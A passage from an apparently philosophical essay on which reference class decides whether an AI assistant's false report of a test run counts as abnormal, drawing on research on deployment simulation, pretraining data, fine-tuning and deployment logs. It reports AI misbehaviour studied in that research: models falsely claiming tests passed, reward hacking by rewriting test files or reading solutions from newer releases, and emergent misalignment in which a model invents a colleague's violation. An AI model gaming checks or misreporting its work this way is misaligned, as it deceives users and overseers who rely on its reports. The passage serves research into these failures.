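Here $M$ is whoever or whatever makes the report, $P_M(F \mid h)$ is the probability that $M$ makes a false report in situation $h$, and $D(h)$ is the share of cases in which $h$ arises. Choosing a reference class therefore means choosing whose behavior to count ($M$) and in which situations ($D$). In the invented records, $M$ is always the same assistant and only $D$ changes. The hurried coding turns contribute $0.0001 \times 0.8 = 0.00008$ to the overall rate, and the other coding turns contribute the remaining 0.00002.

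In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI try to predict, before releasing a new model, how often it will misbehave. They take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. They write $X \to Y$ for replies by model $X$ in situations drawn from the deployment of model $Y$, which keeps the choice of model separate from the choice of situations.

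This lets them change the situations without changing the model. They ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.2's users and then on conversations from its own users. Across 20 kinds of misbehavior, switching the conversations changed the estimated rates by a factor of at most about 2.5. That is far less than the factor of 8,000 in the invented example, but both sets of conversations came from ordinary ChatGPT use. Restricting the sample to one kind of situation could change the rates much more.

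The four candidate sources for a model's reference class differ on both choices:

| Source | Whose behavior | In which situations |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Mostly human writers | Whatever led people to write, after developers filtered the text |
| Fine-tuning data | People or models that wrote the examples, and earlier versions of this model | Tasks that the developer chose for training |
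| Deployment logs | The released system | Whatever users brought to it |
| Comparable models | Other models of the same kind | Each model's own traffic, or a shared set of tasks |

Moving from one row to another usually changes both columns. Suppose false test reports are rarer in pretraining text than in deployment logs. People might be more honest than the assistant, or they might write about test runs less often. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to compare people and the assistant on the same jobs.

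Comparable models make this easier because they can all answer the same prompts, but the prompts are harder to get. OpenAI points out that outside evaluators generally cannot see real conversations because they are private. One substitute is WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who agreed to publication in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5-series models each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. This holds $D$ fixed while $M$ varies, but old chats may be a poor guide to how an assistant behaves on a long coding job.

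### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's classic rule is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics are available. Thorn expresses this as two principles. If we know the rate in a class, we have a reason to apply it to any member. But we lose that reason if the member also belongs to a narrower class within the first that has a different known rate. In the invented records, 1 in 50 replaces 1 in 10,000, and 4 in 5 then replaces 1 in 50.

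Reichenbach intended the rule for estimating probabilities, but defaults work in a similar way. Once we learn that Tweety is a penguin, we go by what is normal for penguins, not for birds in general. The rule is therefore a natural candidate for deciding what is normal for a model.

Choosing the narrowest class gives no answer when classes overlap and neither contains the other. In Thorn's example, 60% of small-breed dogs live at least twelve years, 40% of boarhounds do, and a dachshund belongs to both classes. If we have no figures for small boarhounds, Reichenbach advises making no judgment. The same could happen with the assistant if we could calculate one rate from the logs for turns with failed tests and another for turns with hurried users, but had too few turns with both to calculate a combined rate.

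With a model, an experimenter can fill that gap by writing prompts that combine the two features. But the model may recognize a written scenario as a test and act differently than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether recorded conversations came from real use or from a test. It classified at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones.

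The rule also needs some limit on what counts as a class. Thorn describes the problem of gerrymandered classes, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg first noticed. One such class contains only the false report we are investigating and the 20 hurried coding turns in which the assistant made no false report. The rate of false reports in this class is 1 in 21. The class is narrower than the class of 100 turns and we know its rate exactly, so under the rule as stated we should use 1 in 21 instead of 4 in 5. Nobody would accept that, and later theories also require classes to be relevant or natural in some sense.

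The word "reliable" is also a problem. With 100 hurried turns, the estimate of 80% has a standard error of about four percentage points, which is good enough for most purposes. If we also required the same programming language and the same kind of bug, only three turns might be left. For a human programmer, the rule would have to stop narrowing the class around there. The stopping point depends on how many cases someone recorded, so better logs could change the verdict on the same act.

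### Running the same prompt again

For a model, though, we can always get more cases. We can run it 1,000 times on the exact prompt that led to the false report. Each run starts from the same state, provided that the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same and it keeps no memory between runs, whereas a person who got the same request 1,000 times would remember the earlier ones and grow tired or suspicious. "This model on exactly this prompt" is therefore a class with reliable statistics, and it is narrower than any class in the table of rates.

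Coding assistants complicate this because they act on things outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues note that a single job can involve hundreds of tool calls, such as running commands or editing files, and that restoring the exact state of every outside system may be infeasible. They had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and a GPT-5.4-based judge compared real continuations with simulated ones. When the simulator had only the conversation, the judge picked the simulated continuation as the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the original record, a matching copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access. A close rerun is therefore often possible, but it takes a lot of reconstruction.

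What do the reruns show? That depends partly on how the software picks each token. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes randomness that designers introduce on purpose from randomness that comes from the implementation. The main deliberate control is a setting called temperature. Imagine that the whole report comes down to one token, with probability $q$ of a false report at temperature 1. At temperature $T$ the probability becomes

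$$p_T = \frac{q^{1/T}}{q^{1/T} + (1-q)^{1/T}}.$$

If $q = 0.6$, a false report has a probability of 0.6 at temperature 1 and about 0.69 at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability approaches 1, because at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token. If $q = 0.4$, the probability approaches 0 instead, and the false report should never occur at temperature 0.

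In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes running a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The runs produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The answers differed because the number of other requests the server was handling changed the order in which the hardware added numbers, and so changed how it rounded them. Once the researchers made the calculations independent of the server's load, all 1,000 answers were identical.

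*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that such effects are negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. A change in server load is therefore most likely to matter when the model is about equally likely to give an honest report or a false one.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that can also make output repeatable at temperatures above 0. The user sets a seed for each request, and this number determines the random choices. If we include the seed in the description of the situation, the false report has a probability of 1 again.

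A model may do the same thing nearly every time it gets a given prompt, even when the seed isn't fixed. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reran potentially harmful requests on four fairly small models, varying the seed and the temperature. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got both refusals and compliant answers, so for most prompts the decision never changed. Refusing a request is different from reporting on tests, but the result suggests that a single-prompt class will often give a rate at or near 0 or 1.

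Taken to its limit, Reichenbach's rule makes the exact prompt the reference class. Under deterministic sampling, the model always does the same thing on a given prompt, so every act has a probability of 1 and counts as normal. The false report then gets no causal responsibility under the witness rule or Beckers and Vennekens's measure, and $\kappa$ gives the user's failure to check the highest possible score. An assistant that lied only once would get the same scores as one that lied on every job.

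Philosophers already knew a version of this difficulty. As Thorn notes, a class that contains only the case itself always has a rate of 0 or 1. Kyburg's remedy treats "either 0 or 1" as too vague to displace the rate in a wider class. That works for predicting whether Flint will live to twelve, because we don't yet know which number is right. When we ask what caused a false report, the report has already happened, so we know the rate is exactly 1 and the remedy doesn't apply.

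The right reference class depends on what we want it for. To predict the next reply, more detail about the prompt is useful, and the ideal is a prediction with probability 1. To decide whether an act was unusual, we need a class broad enough to include cases where the model might act differently. A deterministic assistant can still have a false-report rate of 1 in 50 over coding turns, because it gives false reports on some prompts and honest ones on the rest. Determinism therefore rules out only the single-prompt class as a measure of what is unusual, and leaves open how much wider the class should be.

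### What counts as the same model

To rerun "the same model," we have to know which model it was, and a product name isn't enough to identify it. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. On some topics, a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered questions that users had sent to Fable 5. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that could be enough to affect the measured rate of a rare behavior. If a second model handled 5% of a product's turns and made false reports in 1 of every 50 of them, the product's overall rate of false reports would be 1 in 1,000 even if its main model never made one.

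Using the weights to identify the model avoids this problem, but the same weights can behave very differently in different products. Companies usually put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's first message, and they choose which tools to connect. An assistant that can't run commands can't run tests, so every claim that it has just run them is false. Connecting a tool can therefore change the false-report rate while the weights stay the same.

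We can treat the system prompt and tools as part of $M$ or as part of $h$. The choice doesn't change $P_M(F \mid h)$ for one exact prompt, but it matters when we average over prompts. Suppose a company's system prompt says to end every job by confirming that the tests passed. If $M$ is the whole product, false reports may be typical. If $M$ is only the weights, the company's instructions are one situation among thousands, and the same report may be very unusual.

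Even a single released model may not behave consistently over time. Williams and colleagues tracked rates of misbehavior in four GPT-5-series deployments. For the median category, the rate varied more within a deployment than it changed from one deployment to the next, but the reverse was true for the categories with the largest changes. Changes to the system prompt and other adjustments after release may explain some of the variation within deployments. The model's usual behavior could therefore look different in logs from the week of the false report than in logs from the whole deployment.

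Philosophers disagree about which of these things a user is talking to. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are several coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, including around the model, a single running instance, or a persona (the character it presents). Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favors a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, an essay on the debate, explains that such a conversation can pass through many pieces of hardware, each receiving the earlier context. It also reports that the philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects this account of a persisting conversation partner.

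These views imply very different amounts of evidence about how often the assistant makes false reports. A persona might survive a change of weights, so its record could span several versions of a model, while a thread's record covers only one conversation. If the assistant is a thread and the false report was its first report on any tests, it has no earlier reports to show what is usual for it.

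## What is abnormal if the default comes from training data?

The pretraining text is the earliest record available to compare with the coding assistant's false report. But saying that deception is common in that text could mean three things. The text may often describe deception, as when an honest reporter covers a fraud. Its authors may often deceive, as when someone writes a fake product review that doesn't mention deception. Or a base model trained on the text may give deceptive acts a high probability when it continues a document.

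An archive of fraud trials, for example, would describe deception on nearly every page, though almost none of its authors were deceiving anyone. Counting deceptive authors would give a frequency of real acts, but nobody can do this at scale without knowing what each writer believed. Counting descriptions is easier, but the result mostly reflects what people like to write about. The base model's probability is the most practical of these quantities, since researchers can run the model as often as they like. In the weighted average that gives $p$, the base model takes the place of $M$, and the researcher's prompts determine $D$.

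*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for a broader version of this quantity. The alignment prior is the distribution of aligned and misaligned acts that a base model draws from when prompted to take on a particular persona. An aligned act is roughly one that fits what people want from the system, and deception is one kind of misaligned act.

### Sampling a base model

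A base model does not follow instructions. It continues whatever text it receives, so a researcher has to present the situation as an unfinished document:

1. Write out the user's request, the commands that the assistant ran and their output. End with the label that introduces the assistant's closing report.
2. Sample many continuations at temperature 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged.
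3. Label each continuation as a false report of a test run, an honest report, or no report at all.
4. Divide the number of false reports by the number of reports.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses prompts like this to simulate people in conversations. The prompts contain the dialogue so far and no instructions, and the model starts writing right after the next speaker's name.

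Estimating the rate of a rare act takes many samples. If a model makes false reports at rate $p$, the standard error of the rate estimated from $n$ reports is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. When $p = 0.2$, 1,000 reports give a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. When $p = 0.001$, 1,000 reports contain one false report on average and have a 37% chance of containing none. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of that rate would take about 100,000 reports.

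The last step involves choosing a reference class. Base models often write something other than a report, such as the user's next message. If 300 of 1,000 continuations contain a report and 30 of those reports are false, false reports make up 10% of reports but 3% of continuations. The causal measures compare a false report with an honest one, so 10% is the better figure here.

The labels identify false reports but don't establish that the model was being deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that even a model fine-tuned to lie may have learned only a simple reflex, without any deceptive strategy. With a base model, it's also unclear whose beliefs would matter, because the model can continue the text of any number of imagined speakers.

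The first step leaves the most freedom. Tice and colleagues told their models that they were AI assistants, but a researcher could instead write a prompt in which a human programmer reports to a colleague. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives some reason to try both. It identifies a direction in the internal activity of two fine-tuned models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, that corresponds to their assistant character. When the researchers pushed the base versions of these models in that direction, the models tended to complete phrases such as "My job is to" as helpful human professionals would. So the assistant character seems to come largely from people in the pretraining text. A prompt about a conscientious human may therefore be as good a default as a prompt about an AI, though the two could give quite different rates.

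Developers often keep their base models private. The released model doesn't seem to be a safe substitute, even for predicting somebody else's words, because fine-tuning may change those predictions as well as what the model writes as the assistant. When a coin flip decides which task the assistant will get, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 treats the coin as fair, but the released version gives more probability to the side that leads to a harmless task. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports the same bias in the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families.

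### One act, many wordings

A shortcut would be to type in one false sentence and read off its probability, but this gives the probability of the sentence, not of the act. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat a language model as a probability distribution over whole sequences of tokens. On that view, an act is a set of sequences, and its probability is a sum:

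$$P(F \mid h) = \sum_{x \in F} \pi(x \mid h)$$

Here $\pi(x \mid h)$ is the probability that the model writes exactly $x$ in situation $h$, and $F$ is the set of all texts that amount to a false report. If a false report has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, that exact text has a probability of about one in a million. The model could still make a false report one time in five, because a vast number of other texts say the same thing and their probabilities add up.

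Comparing the probabilities of one false sentence and one honest sentence doesn't help either. Suppose the model has only one honest wording, "I did not run the tests", with a probability of 0.02, and 500 false wordings with a probability of 0.0004 each. The honest sentence is 50 times as likely as any one false sentence. But the false wordings have a total probability of 0.2, so a false report is ten times as likely as an honest one.

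Multiple-choice questions avoid this by reducing each act to a single letter. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) measures choices in moral dilemmas by the log-probability of each option, and shuffles the options because a model may favor whichever comes first. However, the deceptive option is then always listed, and a model that would almost never come up with a false report by itself might still choose one fairly often from a list of two. A multiple-choice rate therefore does not estimate $p$ for unprompted behavior.

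### Fiction, selective reporting and filters

Pretraining text is not a fair sample of how anyone behaves. Much of it is fiction, where characters lie because the plot requires it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that stories about humans can still change what an assistant does. The study fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which a knowledgeable character helps someone. In 100 of them (1.7%), the other character insults the helper, who then gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in none of its conversations with polite users and in 16% of those with rude users, up from 0.3% without fine-tuning.

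Whether that 16% is high or low depends on which stories we compare it with. The rate is 1.7% across all the stories, but nobody insults the helper in 5,900 of them. Among stories that contain an insult, it is 100%. The model's behavior with rude users therefore looks about nine times as frequent as in its training data if we count all the stories, and about a sixth as frequent if we count only those with an insult.

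Not all characters have the same influence, either. In other experiments from the same paper, the assistant picked up habits more often from characters who resembled it, such as helpful characters as opposed to dismissive ones. A plain count gives a villain's lie and a kind doctor's lie equal weight, but the doctor's probably matters more to what an assistant learns. (These experiments used fine-tuning on small sets of stories, so the effect of fiction during pretraining could be different.)

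Selective reporting also distorts the training text. Thousands of honest test reports may each leave only a line in a private log, while one invented report that takes down a website may lead to articles that people copy and discuss for years. Deception would then look more common in the text than it is in life. But successful lies look like honest statements, so a count of described deceptions misses many real ones. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

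Developers then decide which text to keep. Tice and colleagues, in one of their experiments, used a blocklist that flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data for discussing AI. Minder and colleagues used a classifier to find harmful documents, which made up 5.5% of the tokens in their data. A filter for toxic language could easily remove threats and leave polite lies in place. Anyone who takes the pretraining text as the default therefore accepts the developer's filter as part of what is normal.

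### Pretraining on text about AI misbehavior

Tice and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by training four language models that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained, in a last stage, on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data. One model got the ordinary text, and another got text without most discussion of AI. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

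The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. The topics included deception, seeking power and deliberately underperforming. The synthetic documents covered the situations in questions drawn from articles, but not in those drawn from textbooks. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning.

| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
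|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, and the questions cover much more than deception, so the 45% doesn't mean that the first model misbehaves almost half the time. The differences between models are more informative. Adding good examples had a far larger effect than adding bad ones, and the bad examples had no measurable effect on the textbook questions.

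Small changes to the training text can still reverse a causal verdict. Under the witness rule with its cutoff at one half, the misaligned choice is atypical for the model trained on ordinary text (45%) and typical for the one trained with added bad examples (51%), so only the first model's choice could count as a cause of harm. The rule has the odd result that a developer would reduce its model's share of causal responsibility by training it on worse text.

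The effects partly survived fine-tuning. When the researchers gave all four models the same further training and a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest answers, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action in 34% of article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. But the model trained with added bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so the base models' ranking was a poor predictor of their ranking after fine-tuning.

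OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging test of the same kind of intervention on a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies still differed in the expected order, though by less. On tests in which the models acted as agents, including one on falsifying logs, the average scores did not differ significantly. In several tests, the copy trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on documents about aligned AI, and the researchers had no good explanation for this.

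Minder and colleagues obtained a lasting effect by a different method. For models with up to 3 billion parameters, they inserted short first-person reflections, written to fit a set of values, into about 10% of the pretraining documents, then trained the assistant to speak in the same voice. Models trained on the reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values and chose fewer risky actions in unfamiliar dilemmas, some of which involved deception. Just filtering out harmful documents did not produce this improvement, and neither did adding the reflections only at the end of pretraining.

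These results make the base model a weak predictor of what a finished assistant will do. It could still serve as a default, since a default does not have to predict behavior. It shows how the assistant would have acted without the developer's later training, so it helps identify what that training changed. It is less useful for judging whether a behavior is unusual for an assistant.

### What developers demonstrate, prefer and reward

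Fine-tuning data seems a more natural default because developers choose it to shape how the assistant behaves. But it contains at least three kinds of record, and an act can be rare in one and common in another.

Demonstrations are examples for the model to imitate, so we can count acts in them directly. But a count over the whole set can be badly misleading. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who choose trading ships according to an egalitarian charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favored the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored profit over the charter reduced that rate to 13%.

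In that second training set, profit and the charter conflict in only 2% of examples, and the choice is profit in every one. The model could learn what to do in such a conflict only from those examples. The insult stories have the same pattern. In both cases the narrower class is the better guide to what the model learned, which supports Reichenbach's rule.

Preference data, by contrast, records which answers raters like. Raters typically compare two answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. If raters prefer "all tests pass" to an honest admission in 70 of 100 comparisons, the 70% measures their taste, not how often people make false reports. Raters may also have no way of checking whether the tests ran. Their tastes vary too, and Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which raters agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*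 (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an assistant trained on simulated conversations and feedback became less honest when only 10% of the simulated users were biased.

Reinforcement learning also shifts the default toward whatever earned reward, which may not be what the developer meant to reward. A model engages in reward hacking when it scores well by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that an early version of the MiMo model tended to do this. In one case, a model assigned to fix a bug installed a newer release of the software and read the solution there. Such flaws are common. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of training tasks during the run, even though the developers had audited the tasks in advance.

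*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of demonstrated and rewarded behavior. A model must combine some numbers into an expression that equals a target, and a test file checks the result. The model can edit both the problem file and the test file, so it can pass by solving the problem or by cheating, for example by making the test always return "True". Training rewards any pass, while the researchers separately check whether the answer is correct.

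When eight ordinary models were trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then trained the other models on about 15,600 demonstrations from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every one that passed the test, including the 1.2% that cheated. After this stage the models still almost never cheated. Several began exploiting the test within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, though Llama3.1-8B never did. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated 96.3% of the time at temperature 0 and 85% at temperature 1.

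The demonstrations seem to have influenced how the models cheated as well as whether they did. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned from reward alone, changed the target number to one it could reach. In another experiment with sets of 2,000 demonstrations, a larger share of cheating examples led to earlier cheating.

The rate of cheating was 1.2% in the demonstrations, near zero in the model that had just learned from them, and 96.3% in the same model after reinforcement learning. Because the model's own attempts supply the cases, the rewarded default shifts during training, from mostly honest attempts early on to mostly dishonest ones by the end. Anyone who uses this record has to say at which training step they are counting.

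### A penalty for leaving the default

Developers already use a measure of how far a model has moved from a default. When they train a model $\pi$ by reinforcement learning, they often subtract a penalty for its divergence from a reference model $\pi_0$. Korbak and colleagues write the quantity to maximize as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

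The first term is the average reward, and $\beta$ controls how heavily the new model is penalized for departing from the reference model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every text the same probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that one estimates it by sampling text from the new model and computing that text's probability under the reference model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the reference is often the model produced by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, not the base model. In practice, the developer applies the penalty at each token, as the difference between the two models' log-probabilities.

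We can apply the same idea to an act. If the probability of a false report rises from 0.001 in the reference model to 0.2 in the new one, the log ratio is

$$\ln\frac{0.2}{0.001} = \ln 200 \approx 5.3.$$

The divergence averages such ratios over what the new model does. If we sort all texts into false reports and everything else, it comes to

$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.001} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.999} \approx 0.88.$$

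The divergence over exact texts is at least this large, and any excess comes from changes in wording within the two groups. A model that learned to write more cheerfully could therefore have a large divergence even if its acts stayed the same. To measure a change in acts, we have to group the texts by act first.

Korbak and colleagues also derive the best possible model under the penalty. Its probability for each text is the reference probability multiplied by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. In our example, suppose all false reports receive one reward and all other texts another. For false reports to go from one in a thousand to one in five, their odds must rise from 1:999 to 1:4, a factor of about 250. This requires a reward about $5.5\beta$ higher than that of other texts. With $\beta = 0.1$, the difference is 0.55 points, so a modest flaw in the reward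 can cause this increase even with the penalty in place.

The penalty is also larger for adding a new habit than for removing an old one. Raising the false-report rate from 0.001 to 0.2 incurs a penalty of 0.88, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.001 incurs only about 0.22. Still, if flawed demonstrations had already given the reference model a false-report rate of 0.2, making the model honest would incur that smaller penalty.

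The causal measures use the reference probability $p$ itself, so a log ratio can't replace it in causal verdicts. An act with $p = 0.001$ is rare, but its log ratio is 0 if its probability is the same in both models. An act that rises from 0.4 to 0.8 has a positive log ratio (0.69), although it was common from the start. The log ratio is more relevant to how far training is responsible for the act, which matters when the developer is among the candidates for blame.

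### Acts that nobody demonstrated

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior leads to much broader bad behavior.

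Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on right or wrong answers in one field and tested whether it would contradict its own beliefs under pressure. On factual questions, its honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on incorrect mathematics. With medical answers, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. The test first establishes what the model believes, so these lies are closer to deception than simple errors are. But incorrect mathematics did not lower honesty on a set of disinformation tasks, and when the researchers mixed bad medical answers into ordinary data at 5%, the same model deceived slightly less on another benchmark than it did without them.

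The new behavior can also be common in some situations and nearly absent in others. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary test questions. The rate for the same questions was 25% when a system prompt told the model to format its answers like code. Further training on 10,000 harmless examples did not remove the effect.

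Reward hacking can spread in the same way. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating, and the prompt hinted at how. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up cheating almost every time, and its misalignment on other evaluations rose as it cheated more. In one of these evaluations, the model works as a trading assistant and can invent a compliance violation by a human colleague to expand its own role, though the coding problems contained nothing of that kind. The finding replicates earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025).

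How often the model cheated during training does not explain the spread by itself. When Jose and Stastny told the model in training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to. They note that another replication found no benefit from such a prompt. They also tried to teach the model the same idea beforehand with about 56,000 synthetic documents. The model then spoke more favorably of reward hacking, but learning to reward hack made it even more misaligned, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

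### Are undemonstrated acts abnormal?

The insecure-code data contains no factual questions, so it provides no evidence about whether lying in response to one is abnormal. If the reference class is the examples where a user asks a factual question, it contains neither lies nor honest answers, and the rate of lying is zero divided by zero. Using every example in the data as the reference class hides this lack of evidence, because the rate of such lies is then zero and the measures treat them as maximally abnormal.

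One could instead call an act abnormal if the training data gave no reason to expect it. By that standard, some emergent acts are fairly normal. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had an AI system predict failures from fine-tuning data, and its forecasts were well above chance, though not yet reliable enough to guide the choice of data. But fine-tuning data alone is not always enough to predict behavior. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values because they had been trained on different documents beforehand. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict some of a model's later alignment scores from its internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found, in a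 small artificial setting, that misalignment on hard tasks spread more widely when pretraining had included more misaligned data, with little effect for easy tasks. What a person could have expected therefore depends on which stages of training they knew about, so judging normality by predictability also requires choosing a reference class.

For the cheating in *Countdown-Code* we have actual figures. Suppose someone takes a passed test from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as proof that it solved the problem and doesn't look at the test file. A rewritten test misleads them much as the coding assistant's false report misled our user. If 30% of people fail to check, the probabilistic measures give these verdicts:

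| Default | Rate of cheating | Greater cause of the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 1.2% | The cheating |
| Model after demonstrations, before reinforcement learning | Near 0 | The cheating |
| Raters' preferences | No rate | No verdict |
| Model after reinforcement learning | 96.3% | The failure to check |

Measuring the pretraining default would require a separate sample from the base model. If that model rarely rewrote tests, rewriting them would be abnormal under this default, as it is under the demonstrations. The divergence penalty would also use the default in the second row if the developer chose the fine-tuned model as its reference, and under that default the cheating is nearly as abnormal as possible.

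The people who made the training data and the test could also be to blame. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone or from the demonstrations alone. It roughly took both, so we can compare the person who let cheating demonstrations through with the person who left the test file open to editing. Khalifa and colleagues describe keeping every demonstration that passes as common practice, and the number of fixes in *Avalon-M1* suggests that exploitable tasks are common too. If both are typical of how developers work, the witness rule counts neither as a cause, and a statistical default based on the industry's own habits would clear everyone who built the system. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to cheat from the reward alone, so the comparison doesn't apply to it.

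## What is abnormal if the default comes from deployment logs?

Training data helps explain why an assistant makes false reports, while deployment logs show how often it makes them to real users. The logs therefore supply an agent-level norm, one set by what this particular agent usually does. Someone who calls the coding assistant's false report unusual "for this assistant" is making a claim about its logs.

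### Reading a rate from the logs

Nobody can read every conversation, so a developer estimates the rate of a misbehavior in three steps:

1. Pick assistant turns at random from real conversations.
2. Have a grader, usually another language model, check each turn against a fixed description of the misbehavior.
3. Divide the number of flagged turns by the number of turns graded.

Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4 with about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from March 2026. GPT-5 Thinking judged only the last reply in each conversation. When the misbehavior was a kind of dishonesty, the grader also read GPT-5.4's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

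GPT-5.4 lied about tools, by misstating a tool's output or inventing a result, in 206.8 of every 100,000 turns, or about 1 in 480. It misrepresented its work as complete in 259.1 and concealed uncertainty in 246.8. The sample is large enough that chance has little effect on these rates. The standard error for lying about tools is about 5 per 100,000.

A false report of a test run could count as lying about tools, as misrepresenting completed work, or as both. Because one turn can fall into both categories, adding the two rates could count some turns twice. The share of turns with at least one of these misbehaviors is between 259.1 and 465.9 per 100,000.

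If $p = 0.002$, the report is clearly abnormal. It counts as a cause under the witness rule, and the probabilistic measures rank it as a greater cause than the user's failure to check unless fewer than 1 user in 500 fails to check. The logs are much less useful for estimating that second rate, $a$, because they record the user's next message but not whether the user opened the command log before sending it.

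As in the invented company records, a narrower class could give a much higher rate. If 1 turn in 50 used a tool and all the lies about tools came from those turns, about 10% of the turns that used a tool would contain such a lie.

The categories also don't quite match the definition of deception. One of them, fabricated facts, had a rate of 322.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. It requires the chain of thought to indicate that the model does not believe what it presents as true. This is close to the condition that a deceiver lacks the belief it causes, but the grader doesn't establish that the user believed the claim or that the model intended the user to believe it.

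### A new model has no logs

A model has no deployment logs on the day it is released. If it misleads someone that day, we could judge whether this is abnormal by using its predecessor's logs or a forecast of the new model's own behavior. Deployment simulation produces such a forecast by having the new model write the next reply in conversations from the older one.

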